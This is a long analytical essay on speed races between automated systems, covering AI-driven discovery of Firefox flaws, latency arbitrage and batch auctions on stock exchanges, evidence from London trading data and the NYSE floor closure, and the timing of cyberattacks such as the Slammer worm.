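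Mozilla argues that automated tools used to miss many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. This favoured attackers, who could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders could not search all their code with such care. If AI can find everything that an expert can, defenders can search the whole program with little effort and leave no flaws for attackers to find. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen in the new batch, so Mozilla doubts that later models will uncover entirely new kinds.

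The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, also thinks the technology favours defenders, provided that they can make repairs and get them to users quickly.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 flaws in Firefox, which shows that the supply had not run out. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that security repairs now take 27 per cent of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier. The head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, remains optimistic that his engineers can fix flaws before criminals use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the large number of discoveries could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

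The number of flaws found depends heavily on the search method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes work at Arizona State University on the kernel, or core, of Linux. Mythos had reportedly found 479 flaws in the kernel. The university's team found about 300 with older GPT models, about 600 after improving how the models worked through the code, and about 1,000 after training them on known flaws. The team then found flaws faster than it could report them with proposed fixes. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET, who wrote the article, hopes that discoveries will peak and then decline as AI works through the stock of old software and checks new software before release, but he says this may be "misplaced optimism".

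Published counts of flaws cannot yet show whether that peak is near. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, call them an unreliable measure of security because companies do not have to publish flaws they find themselves. Firefox has also started to list individually some flaws it used to group together, which raises its count without making the browser less safe.

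Whether defenders can fix every weakness an attacker finds depends on how much the two sides' discoveries overlap. Lohn imagines a defender whose AI finds a million weaknesses and an attacker whose weaker AI finds a thousand. If the defender's AI finds everything the attacker's does, the attacker has nothing left to exploit once the defender has fixed its finds. If both draw at random from the same pool, a defender that had fixed 99 per cent of the pool would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of having fixed all thousand of the attacker's finds. To have an even chance, it would need to fix 99.93 per cent.

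Defenders must also repair the flaws they find. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a defender who can keep exploitation under control only if discovery and repair both outpace the growth in attacks, so the slower of the two sets the limit. A defender that discovers flaws at a rate of 10 and repairs them at a rate of 4 can withstand growth of just under 4, and doubling its rate of discovery does not raise that limit. With a fixed budget, it does best to keep the two in balance. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) likewise concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough, and tests adding network segmentation and automated repair.

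A repair can even help attackers at first, because comparing the old version of a program with the new one shows them where the flaw was. The Russian journalist Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 can turn a Firefox repair into an attack on older versions. Attackers may not need to wait for the repair. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, before the public repair came out. Volunteers who maintain shared software often keep a flaw secret while they fix it, but a rumour may now be enough for attackers to find it. Firefox has released updates more often since September 2026, which is not possible for a factory that can stop its machines only once a year.

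Equal access to AI might preserve the present balance. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models what happens when AI makes both attack and defence four times as fast. Flaws appear and disappear sooner, but the average number open at any moment stays the same. When only the attacker speeds up, that number rises sharply. In this model, a defender whose attacker automates must do the same to keep its position, as the pessimists predict.

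*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 direct contests between AI agents, in which defenders repaired 54 per cent of flaws and attackers gained entry through 28 per cent. The difference was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests may be too few to detect a real advantage for either side. It also holds that only AI agents are fast enough to keep out other AI agents, which Hutchins would dispute.

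Defenders could avoid the search for flaws by writing software they can prove secure. Such a proof shows mathematically that a program always obeys a stated rule, for example that no user can read another's files. Lohn notes that not even a superintelligent attacker could break such a program directly. It would have to attack the proof's assumptions, such as that the hardware works properly, and defenders could concentrate on protecting those. He thinks that proving large amounts of software secure might take superhuman AI, or very many AI designers as good as human experts, and that before then there may be a period in which expert AI attackers beat expert AI defenders.

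Proofs would not stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, since the program would be obeying its rules when it let him in. Hutchins's precautions would still be necessary. Even if the defenders won, the work would not return to people, because programmers keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and machines would have to go on checking it. Mozilla warns that as AI writes more programs, they could outgrow human understanding, and their flaws could become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. It wants critical software to remain simple enough for people to follow.

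## The view that rules create the race and can end it

Budish and colleagues blame the speed race in automated stock trading on the exchanges' rules. In their theory, firms race because exchanges handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, and a small change to that rule would remove the reason to race. Arguments about automated trading usually concern the traders instead. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, reports that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient, while critics worry that it makes them unstable and unfair to investors who cannot afford the equipment.

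### How an exchange creates a prize for speed

An investor who wants to buy a share needs someone willing to sell one at that moment. A market maker is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares. It posts two quotes, for example an offer to buy at $99.95 and an offer to sell at $100.05. The gap between them, here 10 cents, is the bid-ask spread. If the share is worth $100, the market maker earns half the spread, 5 cents, on each share it buys or sells.

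Suppose the market maker has offered to sell 1,000 shares at $100.05 when a public announcement raises their value to $100.50. Six firms, including the market maker, have equally fast computers and receive the news at the same instant. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. The other five send orders to buy at $100.05, because whoever gets the shares gains 45 cents on each, or $450 in all.

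The exchange must process the six messages in some order, and the market maker's cancellation has a one in six chance of coming first. Five times out of six, the market maker loses $450, although nobody knew more than it did or had better equipment. This is called latency arbitrage, or sniping. A price move in a related market can also trigger it. For example, when the price of a contract on the S&P 500 share index moves in Chicago, the price of a fund that tracks the same index should move too, and traders race to take the fund's outdated quotes. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, counts hundreds of closely linked pairs like this one.

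Market makers cover their losses by charging investors a wider spread. Suppose each piece of news moves the price by 50 cents, up or down, and nine investors trade 1,000 shares each between pieces of news. At 5 cents a share, half the 10-cent spread, they pay the market maker $450. It loses an average of $375 to snipers and keeps $75. Each of the five snipers has a one-in-six chance of winning $450, so each also expects to make $75. No firm would gain by changing roles, so the spread stays at 10 cents. Together, the six firms make $450, all of it from investors.

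A slower firm could post the same quotes. Snipers would beat it every time, so it would collect $450 from investors, lose $450 to snipers and break even. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, reach the same result in a fuller model. The result shows that a firm can lose every race and still break even. It does not show that a human trader would, because the slow firms in the model are skilled users of algorithms and only a little slower than the fastest.

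### Why spending on speed never removes the prize

In 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13, and faster connections soon made it obsolete.

Such spending changes who wins the $450 but not the amount, which depends on how far the news moves the price and how wide the spread is. If all six firms become twice as fast, each still has one chance in six. Between 2005 and 2011, traders became much faster at exploiting gaps between the S&P 500 contract and the fund, but Budish reports that competition did not eliminate these opportunities, which looked like a "constant".

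The prize also determines how much firms spend in total. If keeping up with the fastest costs a firm $50 for each piece of news, and six firms expect $75 each, a seventh can profit by joining, and so can an eighth. With nine, each expects $50 and just covers its costs. Together they spend the whole $450 prize on speed, and investors pay for it through the spread. If the equipment cost half as much, 18 firms could compete, and total spending would again be $450.

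### How a batch auction removes it

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. During each interval, firms send in orders and cancellations without seeing one another's. The exchange then finds the price at which supply equals demand and carries out all the trades at that price. Unmatched orders carry over to the next auction.

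Holding auctions at intervals makes a small head start nearly worthless. Suppose a sniper can react a tenth of a millisecond sooner than the market maker. When an exchange handles orders continuously, that advantage matters every time there is news. In an auction held every 100 milliseconds, it matters only if the news comes too late for the market maker to cancel its orders before the auction closes but early enough for the sniper to respond, which happens about one time in a thousand.

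Even in the thousandth case, the snipers have to outbid one another. Suppose the shares are now worth $100.50, the market maker's old offer to sell at $100.05 is still there when the auction closes, and five firms want to buy. A firm that bids $100.20 will lose to one that bids $100.30, so each has reason to bid higher until the price reaches $100.50. The market maker then sells its shares for what they are worth, even though it was too slow to cancel its offer.

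That protection depends on having at least two snipers in the auction, because a lone sniper has no rival to bid up the price. Haas, Khapko and Zoican (2020) find in *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* that faster trading brings more snipers into each auction, which increases competition and narrows the spread. In their model, batch auctions reduce what fast traders earn from information, which partly supports the proposal. But the model also suggests that some speed remains useful to investors, whereas in the simpler theory the race is pure waste.

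Market makers would still need a spread, because some traders know things that are not yet public. Suppose that, in the example above, private information moves the price by 50 cents as often as public news does. The market maker then needs a spread of about 18 cents with continuous trading and 10 cents with batch auctions. The auctions save investors the cost of sniping but not the cost of trading against better-informed people.

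The auctions would not bring back human traders either, because a tenth of a second is still too short for a person to react. They would replace the race for speed with a competition on accuracy, which machines might also win.

### Why exchanges keep the old rule

All 13 US stock exchanges were still handling orders continuously in 2020, according to *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (2020), an early version of the 2024 paper. If batch auctions would save investors money, an exchange might be expected to attract customers by offering them. The published version explains why exchanges kept handling orders continuously by looking at how they make money.

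Stock exchanges earn very little from trading itself. In the United States they charge the buyer and the seller an average of $0.0001 a share each, so a trade of 1,000 shares brings in 20 cents. US rules let every exchange trade every listed stock, and forbid an exchange to complete a trade at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. Traders can therefore treat all the exchanges as one large market, and any exchange that raises its fee loses their orders.

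Exchanges sell speed through fast data feeds and colocation, the right to put a computer close to the exchange's own. Only Nasdaq can sell a place beside Nasdaq's computers, and a place there doesn't help a trader in a race on the New York Stock Exchange, so each exchange has some power to set its price. Nasdaq once sold four grades of colocation. The most expensive was about 2 microseconds faster than the cheapest and cost about ten times as much. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015, several times what the groups earned from trading fees. Assuming growth of 10 per cent a year, the researchers put the figure for 2022 at $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion.

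An exchange that adopted batch auctions would lose this income, but it could gain more than it lost if no other exchange adopted them. Suppose sniping is worth $100 million a year and there are three exchanges and six fast firms. The model implies that the exchanges can collect at most about $30 million a year by selling speed, or $10 million each if they share it equally. They cannot collect more because the fast firms could move their quotes, and with them the trading, to a cheaper exchange.

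If one exchange then adopts batch auctions, market makers there no longer lose money to snipers and can offer narrower spreads. Investors move there for the better prices, and the exchange can charge them slightly less than they save. In the model, it earns more than $83 million a year. If a second exchange copies it, the two compete until their fees fall to zero, and neither can sell traders a speed advantage. The table shows one exchange's yearly income in millions of dollars.

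| | Both rivals keep the old rule | A rival adopts batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the old rule** | 10 | 0 |
| **Adopt batch auctions** | 83 | 0 |

An exchange that had to choose only once would adopt batch auctions, since it might gain and could not lose. All three exchanges would reason the same way and end up with nothing, instead of $10 million each. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here the players' restraint harms everyone else. The race would stop if trading firms could all agree to hold back, but it continues when exchanges all hold back from adopting the auctions.

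Exchanges can keep up that restraint because they face the choice repeatedly, and each knows that the others would copy it if it changed its rule. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a permanent income of $10 million a year is worth $200 million today. A single year at $83 million is worth only $79 million, so an exchange that expects rivals to copy it within a year will keep the old rule. It would need a head start of about three years to profit from changing. A small exchange that earned only $2 million a year from speed would profit after just one year, because the income it gave up would be worth only $40 million.

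The most thorough attempt at reform came from the Chicago Stock Exchange, a small exchange with little trading and little income from speed. In 2017 it proposed a speed bump that would have given market makers time to cancel outdated quotes. Larger exchanges opposed the proposal. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

One case that fits the model does not prove it. In the model, exchanges can sustain the old rule together but need not, and their inaction may have other causes. A new exchange faces heavy legal costs, and brokers do not always send orders where their customers would do best. The prediction that a lone reformer would succeed also depends on the US rules that make it easy to trade on any exchange. Without them, traders might stay away from a better exchange because everyone else was still at the old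 one.

Investors could pay for a better exchange themselves, but few have much reason to. Sniping costs them about half a cent on every $100 they trade, which a pension fund can easily overlook. Across the world's stock markets, this adds up to around $5 billion a year, so the handful of trading firms and exchanges that share the money have a strong incentive to protect it.

### Forcing a change, or starting one

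In 2014 Mary Jo White, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said she was wary of rules meant to set the best trading speed but open to solutions that exchanges chose for themselves, including batch auctions. She assumed that exchanges would act if regulators let them. According to the theory of Budish and colleagues, exchanges may not act even then, because the changes that would help investors would hurt exchanges.

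A regulator could order every exchange to hold batch auctions, and in the model this works. But it may only need to persuade one exchange to start, since investors would move there and the other exchanges would have to follow. It could do this by temporarily forbidding other exchanges to copy the first, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some drugs that cannot be patented. The paper's rough calculation suggests that one or two years of protection might be enough.

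Another way is to make it cheaper to open an exchange. IEX, a newcomer, reportedly raised over $100 million before it won approval in 2016. Uncertainty adds to the cost. If applying costs $50 million and the chance of approval is one in two, applicants would spend an average of $100 million per approval. A regulator could halve that figure without paying a subsidy by announcing in advance which designs it would accept.

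The SEC took a step in this direction in 2019 by inviting new designs for trading stocks that seldom trade. It mentioned batch auctions as one possibility and signalled that, if an exchange tried a new design, it might stop other exchanges from trading such stocks listed there. Speed probably matters least in these stocks, so even a successful trial would not affect the main race.

### Contests with a gatekeeper and contests without one

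The theory applies outside finance only where a gatekeeper can control the pace for everyone. An exchange is such a gatekeeper because its computer must process every trade before it takes place. The exchange can make extra speed useless, so it does not need to inspect anyone's equipment or persuade anyone to slow down. This avoids the pessimists' objection that rivals could never verify a joint slowdown.

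Banks have similar power over payments. If a bank holds every large transfer to a new recipient for a day, a thief whose software can empty an account in a second must still wait, and the owner has a day to notice. The bank does not need the thief's agreement. But honest customers must wait too, and may move to a bank that pays at once. A regulator can prevent this by imposing the same delay on all banks. A bank that charges extra for instant payment might resist, much as exchanges protect the income they earn from speed.

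Courts can control the pace more easily, because the parties to a lawsuit usually cannot take it elsewhere. If the rules allow three weeks to answer a claim, the other side still has time to think even if a lawyer's software drafted the claim in a minute. The three weeks help less if the software drafts 200 claims. To deal with volume, the court would have to charge for each document or limit how much each side may file. A batch auction addresses only speed, so it would do nothing about a flood of spam.

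Criminals do not need permission to automate, and no institution can make them all slow down. A company can slow down activity only on its own network, and it cannot stop a gang from using AI to choose targets or write malicious software. Against criminals, changing the rules therefore amounts to preparation, because each defender has to make and enforce its own rules.

An exchange can collect traders' orders for a tenth of a second and process them together. No one has similar control over two armies at war. States can agree on limits by treaty, but each must then trust or inspect the others, and any of them can leave. A treaty therefore depends on all sides returning to human speed together, which pessimists doubt they will do.

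Even where a gatekeeper exists, it must want the change or answer to someone who does, and it must be hard to avoid. In Critch's story, slow human-run banks lose their power as gatekeepers because companies abandon them for digital currencies.

### Four questions that divide the three views

The three views differ on whether the slow side loses, and how badly. Pessimists expect it to fail eventually, while people who stress preparation think a well-built defence can be slow and still lose little. In the sniping model, whether the slow side loses, and how much, depends on the exchange's rule. Researchers can test all of these claims against records of how slower traders and slower defenders have fared.

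People may be able to supervise by choosing goals and limits while machines make the quick decisions. Regulators who write rules for exchanges assume that they can, and Hutchins's lockout rule depends on the same assumption. Pessimists reply that competition will wear the limits away. Supervisors would also need to understand what the machines are doing soon enough to step in.

The views differ most on whether all sides can be slowed at once. If they can, lock-in may last only as long as the rule that causes it. Pessimists expect rivals to cheat or to move somewhere with looser rules. The exchanges' reluctance to give up their income from speed supports this view, even in a market with gatekeepers. Preparation matters most if a joint slowdown is impossible, because a defender can prepare without anyone else's consent.

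Finally, they disagree about whether the race will spread to slower work such as hiring, lawsuits and research. Pessimists expect it to, while people who stress preparation point to slow institutions and the value of human judgment. If rules create the race, it should spread wherever a gatekeeper rewards whoever arrives first or sends the most. An employer or a journal could check its own rules for such rewards before people automate their applications or submissions.

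## Do slower traders lose? Evidence from stock exchanges

Slower firms on the London Stock Exchange lose almost every race for an outdated quote, yet they post more than half of the quotes that other firms trade against. Stock exchanges offer unusually good evidence on the cost of being slow because their computers record the time of every order to a tiny fraction of a second.

### How to see the losers of a race

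Ordinary market records list every quote, cancellation and trade but leave out failed attempts. If five firms try to buy the same outdated offer and one succeeds, the record shows a single purchase, which looks just like one that no other firm attempted.

Aquilina and colleagues identified the losers from messages between traders and the exchange, which notifies a firm when it arrives too late. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain all the messages for the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in the autumn of 2015. After the researchers dropped one day of damaged data, they had 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days. A clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timed each message to within a microsecond.

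The study counted a race when at least two participants went after the same quote at nearly the same moment and one succeeded while another failed. At least one had to be trying to trade, while the others could be trying to cancel. Their messages had to arrive too close together for the second participant to be reacting to the first. The exchange typically took 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to respond, so two messages less than about 180 microseconds apart were probably responses to the same earlier news. The study calculated this window separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds.

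By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. If traders had sent their messages at random times, two would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. The races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded.

The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, although the average margin was 79 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the second message to reach the exchange won, because small random delays inside the exchange's system reversed the order.

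Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The same six were also the first to lose in about 85 per cent of them, so a firm that often loses races is probably one of the fastest. Much slower firms seldom take part. Some can see from the latest quotes that they are too late and send nothing, so their decision does not appear even in these records.

### What the races cost

The average race was worth only about £2 to the winner, based on the difference between the price in the race and the midpoint of the market's buying and selling prices ten seconds later. Some winners had misjudged the news, and based on prices after one second instead, about a fifth of the races lost money.

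However, the 71,000 daily races together produced profits of about £132,000 a day, or £53 for every £1 million of shares traded outside races. Investors paid about £320 to trade £1 million of shares immediately, measured as the difference between the price they got and the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that a market design without sniping, such as batch auctions, would cut this cost by 17 per cent.

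The 17 per cent figure comes from a model, not a trial. It assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings as narrower spreads. The saving falls to 7 per cent if messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other to count as a race, and rises to 42 per cent if the window is 3 milliseconds, which catches races between less advanced firms.

The estimate of $5 billion a year worldwide is less certain. Race profits in London were £42 for every £1 million of all shares traded there. The researchers applied that rate to share trading worldwide, which was roughly $114 trillion in 2018, and got $4.8 billion. The profits they measured directly, over 43 days on one exchange, were about £5.7 million.

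Scaling profits up by trading volume has some support, because differences in volume explained 81 per cent of the day-to-day variation in race profits in London. But nobody knows whether the London rate holds elsewhere, and three US exchange groups account for 58 per cent of the worldwide estimate. US trading is spread over many more exchanges, which gives traders more chances to exploit a price that has changed on one exchange but not yet on another.

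The estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how a race is defined, but this range ignores differences between countries. The figures for world trading also leave out private trading venues, where sniping happens too, and for some exchanges they include opening and closing auctions, where it doesn't. The estimate covers only shares, although traders also race for futures, currencies and government bonds. It is good evidence that the prize is worth billions of dollars, but the exact amount is uncertain.

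### Whether the races have changed since 2015

Nobody appears to have repeated the London study with newer messages from another stock exchange. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2026 review, still relies on it for direct measurements. Exchanges keep their messages private, and researchers may need a regulator's legal powers to get them, as *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (2025) points out.

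Newer public data are consistent with the London results but cannot confirm them. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines futures trading at CME, the Chicago exchange group, where orders also arrive within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation for this timing, but testing that would require records of every participant's orders. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes that public data show only the winners, so there must be more competition than appears in the data.

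Older figures better show how quickly a firm falls behind if it doesn't get faster. Budish, Cramton and Shim measured how long price gaps lasted between the S&P 500 futures contract and the fund tracking the same index. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react in both years would have been in time to exploit more than half of these gaps in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011. Humans were already too slow for most of them in 2005.

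Cryptocurrency traders seem to have gone through something similar. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) studies traders who profit from price differences by making several linked trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the most common gap between the first trade and the second fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. Profits per sequence of trades also fell, whereas the futures traders' opportunities stayed as profitable as before. The comparison is loose because the Binance figures measure how fast traders moved, not how long opportunities lasted.

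### How slow firms stay in business

In the sniping model described earlier, a slow firm loses every race but still breaks even, without quoting a wider spread than its faster rivals.

The London data support part of this account. Firms outside the top six posted 58 per cent, by value, of the quotes taken in races. In the most common pairing, which made up about a third of the value traded in races, one of four especially aggressive top-six firms took a quote from a firm outside the six.

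But snipers do not seem to have singled out the slower firms. Aquilina and colleagues' averages imply that these firms also supplied about 57 per cent of all the quotes taken, in races or outside them. The top firms' quotes were nearly as likely to be sniped. The table shows what each group gained or lost on every £1 million traded against its quotes, judged by the market price ten seconds later.

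| | Top six firms | All other firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Trades in races** | −£170 | −£193 |
| **Trades outside races** | +£35 | +£15 |
| **All trades** | −£9 | −£30 |

On this measure, being slow cost a firm about £21 for every £1 million. Both groups lost heavily in races and made a little on their other trades. The top firms lost only slightly less than the others when someone took one of their outdated quotes.

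Speed helped attackers much more than defenders. The average race drew about three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel, and a cancellation won only one race in ten. Even the top six firms tried to cancel in only about 35 per cent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 8 per cent for other firms. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that a firm has usually heard that someone has taken its quote by the time it works out that the quote is outdated. The loss on each race is small enough for firms to treat as a cost of doing business.

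Everyone who posts quotes appears to lose money in the bottom row of the table, but that result depends on when the researchers checked the price. After a second or less, the average quote in FTSE 100 shares had made a small profit, so a market maker that resells quickly may do better than these losses indicate. The table also leaves out the money that the top firms earn by sniping. The data therefore cannot show exactly how profitable each kind of firm was, but they show that slower firms were still supplying most of the market's quotes.

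These slower firms were still far faster than people. When they did try to cancel a quote in a race, about 86 per cent of the attempts reached the exchange within 3 milliseconds of the start. Their survival shows that a firm can stay in the market without the best technology, but not that it could go back to having people set its quotes.

The history of market making suggests that slower traders do lose. People on trading floors and at desks handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. Pessimists predict this kind of displacement, but speed races may not have been its main cause. Algorithms also narrowed spreads, so a human market maker would have earned less for the same work even if nobody had ever sniped an outdated quote.

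### Who has to race and who does not

Snipers have to race because they profit only by being first. Market makers have to keep up to some extent because they post quotes all day. Their margins are also very small, so a difference of £21 per £1 million matters to a firm that trades hundreds of millions of pounds of shares a day.

Someone who buys shares to keep for ten years has no reason to care about a delay of a few microseconds. Investors still pay for the race through the spread, but they pay the same whether they take a second or a week to decide what to buy. At the London rate, a household that invests £5,000 pays about 27 pence towards the race. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households "need not worry" about this when they save for retirement. A fund that trades £10 billion of shares a year would pay about £530,000, and could not avoid this by buying faster computers, because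 market makers quote the same spread to everyone.

Large investors can sometimes avoid paying the spread by posting a quote and waiting for someone to accept it. A fund that buys £1 million of shares immediately pays about £320 in spread. If its own quote did as well as the average quote from outside the top six, it would lose about £30, measured against the market price ten seconds later. That would be a poor result for a market maker, but a fund that wanted the shares anyway would save about £290. The fund does risk the price rising before anyone sells to it.

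Some of the slow firms in the London data were probably offering attractive prices on behalf of investors. In about 12 per cent of races, someone had improved the price less than 100 microseconds before the race began, for example by offering to sell for less. Firms outside the top six supplied 71 per cent of the quotes taken in these races. Aquilina and colleagues think this fits a theory in which the software that carries out investors' large orders posts an attractive price and fast firms rush to accept it. The investor gets the trade it wanted, so the firm that "lost" the race may be satisfied with the result.

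Investors can lose more directly in dark pools, private trading venues that do not display quotes and often copy their prices from a public exchange. If the copied price is out of date, a fast trader can buy or sell at the old price. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites research that found high-frequency traders on the profitable side of 96 to 99 per cent of such trades. But the sums are small. An earlier study put the potential profits in British dark pools at about £4.2 million a year.

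For long-term investors, machine speed has not led to lock-in. Fund managers can still spend weeks choosing shares and leave the trading to a broker's software. This stable division of labour counts against the pessimists' view, at least for people whose profits do not depend on reacting first.

### What happened when the human traders went home

The New York Stock Exchange, the only US stock exchange that runs a trading floor alongside its electronic market, closed the floor on March 23, 2020 because of COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, so the closure became an accidental test of whether human traders still add anything. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) records that the floor reopened on May 26 with fewer traders.

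The market got slightly worse without floor traders. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared shares affected by the trading floor's closure with similar unaffected shares. Relative to the unaffected shares, the affected shares had wider spreads and less accurate prices after the closure. *Not so fast, robots*, a summary from the University at Buffalo School of Management, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2 to 6 per cent.

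Share prices swung wildly in March 2020, so comparing the market before and after the closure could not have separated the closure's effect from the pandemic's. Comparing two groups of shares over the same days removes any effect the pandemic had equally on both. It does not remove the effect of a shock that hit the New York shares harder, but the researchers could also study two partial reopenings of the floor, which took place under different conditions.

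Floor traders helped for reasons other than speed. Roesch's two reasons are that they pass on information in person that electronic systems do not carry, and that clients can give them some freedom in handling an order. Goldfarb and Lindsay would describe the second as judgment. A broker with a large order to sell might learn from a conversation that a buyer is likely to appear later in the day, and hold back some of the shares.

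A study by the exchange itself had reached a similar conclusion. It found that floor traders narrowed spreads, especially at the end of the day, and saved investors millions of dollars daily, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (May 2020). The exchange had an interest in reporting this benefit, because the floor sets it apart from its competitors, but the independent study also found that spreads widened when the traders left.

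Even so, the exchange did not lose a significant share of trading while the floor was closed. Investors evidently did not find the difference large enough to trade elsewhere, at least for two months. The human traders improved a market in which machines already handled the races, so the closure does not show how an exchange would fare if it kept the people and switched off the machines.

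## Do slower defenders lose? Evidence from cyberattacks

In January 2003 a computer worm called Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it, but it could not infect machines that already had a fix Microsoft had released months earlier. People have directed most serious intrusions since then, and some stages of those intrusions take seconds while others take months.

### A worm that nobody could outrun

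The Slammer worm began to spread shortly before 05:30 Universal Time on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, the number would grow about 130-fold in the minute an administrator might take to read an alert.

The Slammer worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares it with Code Red, a 2001 worm whose infections doubled every 37 minutes. If each worm had started from one machine and never slowed down, Code Red would have taken about ten hours to infect 75,000 machines and Slammer two minutes and 18 seconds. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each computer it contacted, whereas Slammer fitted into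 one short message that needed no reply, so only the network's capacity limited its speed. After about three minutes, its copies were congesting the network and slowing one another down.

People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's messages, which relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because Slammer had already infected nearly every machine it could. Blocking was also unusually easy because Slammer did not use the same port as ordinary web traffic. If it had, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

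Moore and colleagues concluded that administrators could not respond to such a worm and that defences had to become automatic. But a patch had been available since the previous summer, and CU Times' *Fifteen minutes of infamy* (2003) noted that many places had not installed it. A patched machine could not be infected, however fast the worm spread. Its owner could still be affected by infected machines elsewhere, because the flood of messages they sent crashed network equipment, caused flights to be cancelled and put cash machines out of action. One company that ran websites for credit unions told CU Times that the worm had affected its internet provider for a time.

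Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything. Moore and colleagues think people would have needed hours or days to identify a worm that stopped spreading after ten minutes and then lay dormant, so such a worm might have been worse.

### How soon an intruder moves on

In criminal intrusions in 2025, intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to a network to another machine on it, according to CrowdStrike (2026), which calls this interval breakout time. The company calls this 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest intruder took 27 seconds. In another case, data theft began within four minutes of the break-in.

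An analyst on duty can read an alert and disconnect the machine within the average time of 29 minutes, provided that she doesn't need anyone's permission, but nobody can do that within the record time of 27 seconds. To decide whether to let software respond without the analyst, a company would need to know how many intruders come close to the record, which it can't work out from these two figures.

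The average breakout time can also fall because defenders improve. Suppose that five intruders break out after 10 minutes and five after 48, for an average of 29. If defenders start catching all the slow ones before they break out, the average drops to 10 minutes, although no attacker has sped up and half as many succeed. The average includes only intruders who break out, so it also leaves out those who find nothing useful on their first machine.

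CrowdStrike sells software that detects and blocks intruders, and its announcement ends with an offer of a free trial. In the announcement, Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, says that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win". The company's commercial interest does not make the figure wrong, and Hutchins accepts the figure but rejects the conclusion.

### Criminals who agree terms in advance

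Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into computer systems, then pass their access to others, who steal data or lock files for ransom. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, investigates such break-ins for the victims and measures the time between break-in and hand-off. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*).

The 1,300-fold speedup came from preparation, not from criminals working that much faster. The group that broke in used to advertise its access on criminal forums. Now it often installs the second group's software during the break-in, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) adds that this step may be automatic. The two groups have presumably made their deal beforehand. Hutchins and Lohn advise defenders to gain speed in much the same way.

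The change gives defenders less time. After an alert about a malicious advertisement on one employee's computer, they used to have most of a working day before anyone dangerous arrived. Kutscher now advises treating such alerts as urgent. In 2025, 30 per cent of ransomware attacks started from an earlier break-in by someone else, twice the 2024 share.

### Intruders who take their time

While some criminals sped up, the median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to spies and to North Korean IT workers inside foreign companies. The median for both kinds of case was 122 days. Intruders using one piece of spying software stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their network records after 90 days, so investigators could no longer see how these intruders had got in.

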